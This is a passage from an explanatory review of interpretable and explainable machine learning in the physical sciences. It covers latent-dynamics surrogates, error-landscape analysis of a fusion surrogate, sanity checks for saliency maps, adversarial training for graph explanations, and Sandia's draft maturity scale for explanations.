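z is the list of compressed numbers, and A and b are coefficients fitted to the training simulations. Each simulation has its own coefficients because it starts from different settings, such as a different initial temperature. To predict the result for new settings, the program estimates A and b from those of the training simulations, solves the equation, and uses the autoencoder's second network to turn the answer back into a full picture. This is fast because the program solves an equation in three variables instead of 9,216.

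*GPLaSDI* (2023) trains the autoencoder and the equation together and estimates the coefficients with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. *A Comprehensive Review of Latent Space Dynamics Identification Algorithms* (2024) uses these uncertainties to put 95% confidence intervals around the predictions.

*Higher-Order LaSDI* (2025) extends the family to equations with more than one time derivative, which appear in problems such as vibration. *Time-Dependent PDE-Constrained Optimization via Weak-Form Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses the compressed equations for optimization, which may require running a simulation many times to find the best settings.

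### What the compressed equation explains

LaSDI's developers call its equations interpretable. Its linear equations are easy to read, but they aren't necessarily discoveries about the physics. They are simple partly because the neural networks on either side of them are complex. *mLaSDI* (2025) explains that the user specifies the form of the equation and the autoencoder is then trained to satisfy it. Adding nonlinear terms didn't improve accuracy and could make predictions unstable, because the autoencoder already handled the complicated part.

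The coefficients are also hard to interpret because they depend on how the autoencoder represents the compressed state. Suppose this state is a single positive number z, and dz/dt = −z. Another autoencoder could store the same information as w = z², and then dw/dt = −2w. Both equations are linear and give the same predictions, but their decay rates are 1 and 2. So a scientist can't treat either rate as a property of the fluid without knowing what the number represents.

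*LaSDI* also describes a simpler form of compression that reduces this problem. It represents each state as a sum of fixed patterns, with each compressed number giving the strength of one pattern. A scientist can look at the patterns, and the numbers can't be squared because the patterns, scaled by their strengths, must still add up to the original state. In that example, this version needed only slightly more numbers, five instead of three.

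*Revealing Low-Dimensional Structure in 2D Richtmyer-Meshkov Instabilities via Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling* (2025) uses patterns of this type to study what happens when a shock wave crosses the boundary between two fluids. Physicists have proposed many nonlinear equations for simplified features of this process, but a linear equation was enough to describe the compressed numbers. This is a modest finding about the flow, but it is more convincing than it would be if a flexible autoencoder had been trained to make the equation linear.

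### Whether readable models are less accurate

In its 2022 review, the Livermore team takes the common view that more accurate models are usually less explainable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has disputed this since 2019. Rudin argues that people should use intrinsically explainable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In Rudin's view, an after-the-fact explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it could replace the model.

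Rudin also argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the inputs are already meaningful. If many different models fit the data equally well, some are likely to be simple, although finding one may take more work.

Kailkhura and colleagues had suitable data for testing Rudin's claim, since a chemist can understand their 145 attributes. They attributed the accuracy they lost by splitting the model to the simplicity they gained. But each separate model also had fewer compounds to learn from, which could have caused the loss, and all of them still used boosted trees. A fairer test would compare boosted trees with a short decision tree or a formula trained on the same compounds.

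For formulas, the answer depends on whether the true relationship is simple. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of a cooling object measured for 35 minutes. A polynomial fitted the measurements well but predicted that the object would later fall below room temperature, while PySR's formula continued to give sensible predictions. Aldeia and colleagues found that methods usually produced formulas that were either longer than the accepted law and fitted the data better, or shorter and fitted it worse. They point out that with noisy data the longer formula may be fitting the noise, so this may not be a real trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

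LaSDI provides clearer evidence for the review's side. Anderson, Chung and Choi (2025), in *Sequential decoder training for improved latent space dynamics identification*, acknowledge that forcing an autoencoder to obey a simple equation can make its reconstructions less accurate. They trained additional networks to correct the remaining errors. On a plasma problem, the resulting model had lower prediction errors than standard LaSDI and took less time to train. But the added networks are as opaque as the original autoencoder, so the model is no easier to understand.

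Rudin's argument about accuracy is weakest for images such as the TATB micrographs, because a single pixel means nothing to a materials scientist. A possible compromise is a concept bottleneck, which makes a network predict named features first and then calculate its answer from those alone. In 2026, LLNL announced research that applies concept bottlenecks to foundation models, which are large networks that people can adapt to many tasks. For the TATB powder, the features might be crystal size and porosity. The answer could not reflect any details those features left out, and the experts' porosity scores had missed the finest details.

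## Checking the model and its explanation

A model, whether readable or opaque, can be accurate on average and badly wrong in the cases that matter most. This can easily happen with fusion simulations, because a slight change in the inputs can sharply change the result, and physicists are often most interested in the settings where it does. In *Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) present a tool for finding such errors and try it on a version of the fusion team's simulation surrogate.

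### Mapping a surrogate's errors

The surrogate takes five inputs and predicts 12 X-ray images of the implosion and 15 scalars (single numbers, such as the energy yield), almost 200,000 values in all. Its autoencoder has a latent space of 20 numbers. A separate network predicts those numbers from the inputs, and the autoencoder's decoder turns them into images and scalars. A prediction can therefore be bad because the network gets the 20 numbers wrong, or because the autoencoder can't rebuild the images even from the right ones.

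A surrogate is inconsistent with its inverse if the inverse, working backwards from the surrogate's outputs, returns different inputs from those the surrogate started with. In *Improved Surrogates in Inertial Confinement Fusion with Manifold and Cycle Consistencies*, Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2019) list this inconsistency among the reasons many scientists are reluctant to use neural networks as surrogates.

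The tool treats the prediction error as the height of a landscape, with the inputs as positions on the ground. In this invented example, a surrogate has one input with ten settings:

| Input setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The average error is 3, which does not reveal the error of 9. From each setting, the program moves to the neighboring setting with the highest error and repeats until no neighbor has a higher error. Settings 1 to 5 lead to the peak at setting 3, settings 7 to 10 lead to the peak at setting 8, and setting 6 is a small peak by itself.

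To remove minor peaks, the program then measures how far the error must fall on the way from each peak to a higher peak. From setting 6, the error falls from 3 to 2 before rising towards setting 3, a drop of 1. From setting 8, it falls from 5 to 1, a drop of 4. If the user ignores drops smaller than 2, two regions remain to investigate.

The procedure is the same with five inputs, but nobody can draw the landscape directly. The tool shows a simplified contour map of the peaks and links it to plots of the inputs, so users can select a peak and see which input values produced it.

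### Two peaks and an undertrained network

Liu and colleagues ran the tool on 8 million simulations held out from training. They found two regions of high output error, separated mainly by one input, which describes the finer details of the implosion's shape. The autoencoder's own error had two peaks separated in the same way, but the error in the 20 predicted numbers followed a different pattern. This suggested that the autoencoder was the main source of the problem. The images supported this conclusion, because values of the shape input far from zero produced more complicated pictures, which are harder to compress and rebuild.

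The error in the 20 numbers had further peaks of its own. These disappeared when the team trained the surrogate for 80 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 40. This surprised them because the average loss, which training reduces, had seemed to settle long before the 40th epoch. Physicists who looked at the affected images also suspected that a cloud around the dense center was an artifact of the simulator or of how it drew the images, rather than real physics.

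With 100,000 training simulations, the surrogate was always somewhat inconsistent with its inverse for certain inputs. Using 1 million simulations removed this inconsistency but made the worst errors larger until the team also trained for longer.

The case study shows convincingly that an average can hide an undertrained model. But the tool only locates errors and doesn't explain individual predictions. The researchers found the causes by comparing images, retraining the network and asking physicists. The tool's developers ran the case study themselves and compared the tool only with summary statistics. Plotting the inputs of the thousand worst predictions might have revealed some of the same regions with less effort.

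An error landscape also requires the correct answer at every point. A fast simulator can supply 8 million answers, but they are only as accurate as the simulator. For the explosive powder, the Livermore team had just 30 measured strengths. The trust score for new compounds does not need the correct answer for each one because it uses distances to known compounds, but it only estimates whether a prediction is reliable.

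### The same powder in a darker picture

Researchers can catch some errors without knowing the correct answer. If they photograph the same powder twice and the model predicts a different strength from each image, at least one prediction must be wrong.

Zhong and colleagues used this idea in the 2021 study that linked darker micrographs to higher strength predictions. They collected hundreds of images under controlled conditions and tested five machine-learning models.

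The team also tried four ways of normalizing the images to remove differences in brightness. One, histogram equalization, spreads the pixels evenly over the available brightness levels, so that dark and bright images have a similar overall tone. A random forest still predicted higher strengths for images that had started out darker, and the other models and normalization methods gave similar results. This may be partly because normalization can't recover details that the microscope didn't record.

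An ordinary test score might not reveal this flaw, and the flaw could even raise the score if brightness helps a model recognise the lots it was trained on.

The flaw could also affect the edited images in the TATB study. Smaller crystals might have more shadows between them, making the edited image darker, and the regressor might then predict a higher strength because of the darkness. Liu and colleagues used the same beam energy and aperture for all 30 lots, which should have reduced the variation in their training images, but the editor could still change the brightness.

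This possibility is untested. One check would be to give each edited image the same average brightness as its original and run the regressor again. If the predicted strength still rose, average brightness could not be the cause. Since normalization did not fully work in the 2021 study, a better check would also use a regressor trained on images of each lot taken at several microscope settings.

### Four criteria for an explanation

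An explanation is harder to check than a prediction because researchers rarely know the correct explanation. In its 2022 review, the Livermore team recommends starting with a simplified task, where mistakes are easier to see, and proposes four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The explanation does the job it is meant for | Gradually remove the features it marks as important and see whether the prediction changes |
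| Robustness | Similar inputs have similar explanations | Add slight noise to an image, or shift it a little, and compare the explanations |
| Sensitivity | The explanation changes when the model or data changes substantially | Replace the trained network with a random one and compare the explanations |
| Simplicity | The explanation includes only relevant information | Compare the file sizes of different heat maps |

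An explanation can meet some of these criteria and still be worthless. A blank heat map, for example, is perfectly robust and as simple as possible. The tests can also be misleading, because cutting grains out of a micrograph produces an image unlike any real powder. The prediction may then change because the image is strange rather than because those grains were important.

### Heat maps of untrained networks

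The test for sensitivity comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heat map). They took networks trained on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and replaced the learned settings with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. They made a new heat map after each step. By the end, nothing the network had learned remained, so a heat map that showed what it had learned should have changed.

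Plain gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to a slight change in each pixel, passed the test. GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map, also passed. Two "guided" methods, which discard negative values during the calculation, failed. Their maps hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. With some other methods, the numbers changed but the outline of a bird remained visible, so a person could easily have missed the difference by eye.

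Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. One of the guided methods still highlighted most of a digit, so its explanation looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test images may be at fault. When a picture contains only a digit, even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, which is also what a trained network should use. Similar maps from the two networks would then not show that the method is flawed.

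To test this, they added shapes such as rectangles to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Because they had designed the tasks, they knew which part of the image each task depended on. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, one of the methods that had failed, highlighted the correct part, and their maps differed clearly from those for a random network. The same happened with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label.

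This is a good reason not to reject a method because of one failed test, but it doesn't make the original maps more informative. If a trained and an untrained network give the same map for a photograph, a scientist can't use that map to find out what training achieved. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it identifies the right features.

Livermore researchers could build a similar task for powders by adding artificial pores to some grains in a micrograph and training a network to count them. They would then know where a correct heat map should be bright.

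### Training a network to be easier to explain

In *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training*, Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues (2021) tried to improve heat maps by changing the network, whereas most attempts change the method that draws the maps. The Livermore team trained networks to distinguish 402 explosives from 2,524 pharmaceuticals. Each network represented a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as connections, and the heat maps showed which atoms mattered most.

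In ordinary training, the computer adjusts the network to reduce its loss on the training molecules. Adversarial training adds a second term:

L(X) + λ·L(X + φ)

X is the list of numbers describing the atoms, L is the network's loss, and φ is a small change to X. The researchers choose ε, the limit on the size of φ, and λ, the weight of the second term. At each step, the computer searches for the φ within the limit that most increases the loss, then adjusts the network to do well on both the original and the altered molecule. A network trained this way should rely less on features that a tiny change can disrupt.

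The cost was small. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 99%, and adversarial training changed this by at most 2%.

To measure whether the explanations improved, Loveland and colleagues adapted the randomization test. They explained the same molecules using a trained network and a random one, then calculated the correlation between the two explanations. A lower correlation means the explanation depends more on what the network has learned. The average correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.41 for plain gradients but stayed at 0.47 for GradCAM. Neither method improved when the team altered the numbers inside a later layer of the network instead of the atoms' descriptions.

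The fall in correlation from 0.50 to 0.41 is modest. A lower correlation is also not always better, since a heat map of random noise would score close to zero. Yona and Greenfeld's argument applies too, because a random network may respond strongly to the same unusual atoms as a trained one.

The team therefore asked a chemist to choose between explanations of 50 molecules without knowing which method had produced them. The chemist preferred plain gradients with adversarial training in 84.6% of choices. Since 84.6% of 50 isn't a whole number, the chemist may not have made exactly one choice per molecule. The preferred explanations highlighted whole nitro groups, clusters of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms that are common in explosives, while the others highlighted scattered atoms.

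Nitro groups are a sensible clue, and whole groups are easier to read than scattered atoms. But the chemist judged only whether an explanation matched chemical intuition, which does not establish that it described the network correctly. Adversarial training also produces a different network, so the map may be clearer because the new network uses different features. The clearer map helps a scientist who is willing to adopt the new network, but it does not explain the original one.

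Only one of Loveland and colleagues' experiments, on trustworthy and untrustworthy accounts in a Bitcoin network, had known answers to compare with. Adversarial training made no clear difference in that experiment, which used a different explanation method, GNNExplainer, to find important connections rather than important features of each point. The team suggests that adversarial training works best when it alters the same part of the data that the explanation describes.

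### Equally good models, different explanations

Even a correct explanation applies to only one model, and another model that predicts just as well may have a different explanation. Li, Wang and Barnard (2024) give an example in *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences*. They trained three models on simulated nanoparticles of palladium, gold and platinum to predict how rough and complex each particle's surface was, a property relevant to catalysis. A random forest and a boosted-tree model each had an R² of 0.74, a neural network had 0.75, and all three had an average error of 0.03.

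The two tree-based models ranked the inputs similarly, but the neural network ranked them quite differently. Li and colleagues then applied three explanation methods to the neural network alone. The methods agreed that certain inputs were important but ranked others differently.

The explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose crystal size and surface area always vary together in a dataset. A model that used only size could predict as well as one that used only area. Correct explanations of the two models would then identify different causes, and finding out which property mattered would require materials in which size and area varied separately. Different methods can also measure different things about the same model. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy falls when an input is scrambled, while SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs.

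In a drug-discovery example, Li and colleagues trained four models on 1,513 compounds to predict which would block a particular enzyme. The models were 77% to 82% accurate. For one molecule, the same chemical fragment counted in favor of blocking the enzyme in some models and against it in others. A chemist who had trained only one model might have kept or removed the fragment based on its explanation, without knowing that a similarly accurate model would have supported the opposite choice.

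Li and colleagues recommend training a range of good models and then choosing those that best match scientists' expectations and knowledge. Training a range of models is sound advice and would be a useful check on the TATB results. If many regressors with similar accuracy on new lots all predicted higher strength for smaller crystals, the finding would be less likely to depend on one network. But choosing models because they agree with experts means that this agreement cannot count as evidence, and it excludes the models most likely to reveal something new.

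Anirudh and colleagues faced a similar choice with the fusion surrogate. They note that many networks probably have an acceptable error, and that some may represent the physics better than the one that training produces. They narrowed the choice by penalizing surrogates that were inconsistent with their inverse models. Unlike agreement with experts, this requirement does not depend on anyone's expectations about the physics.

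### Rating the maturity of explanations

A laboratory that uses models for serious decisions has to decide how much checking is enough. Sandia, which like Livermore works for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, has proposed a rating scale. Sandia National Labs' *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* (2025) adapts an older scheme for judging simulations in applications such as nuclear waste storage. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, give a draft of the levels:

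| Level | Consequences | Reasons for using an opaque model | Explanations | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Not required | None | Judgment only |
| 1 | Moderate | Partial | Some, local or global | Informal, internal |
| 2 | High | Required | Local and global, with checks | Formal, by an independent internal team |
| 3 | High, and the model drives the decision | Rigorous | Comprehensive, with checks | Independent and external |

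The scale also limits what users may assume about the relationships a model relies on. At level 0, they may assume that these are scientifically reasonable, but at level 3 they may make no significant assumptions of this kind. Level 3 is a demanding standard because equally accurate models can rely on different relationships.

The draft scale sensibly requires more evidence as the consequences grow, and it requires researchers to check their explanations as well as produce them. But it does not specify which checks to use or what counts as passing, so two teams could both reach level 2 with explanations that contradict each other. Goode and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed standards for explainability and that researchers have put little emphasis on assessing explanations. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) describe a wider problem in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy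 Scientific Machine Learning*, writing that the development of good modeling practices has lagged behind.
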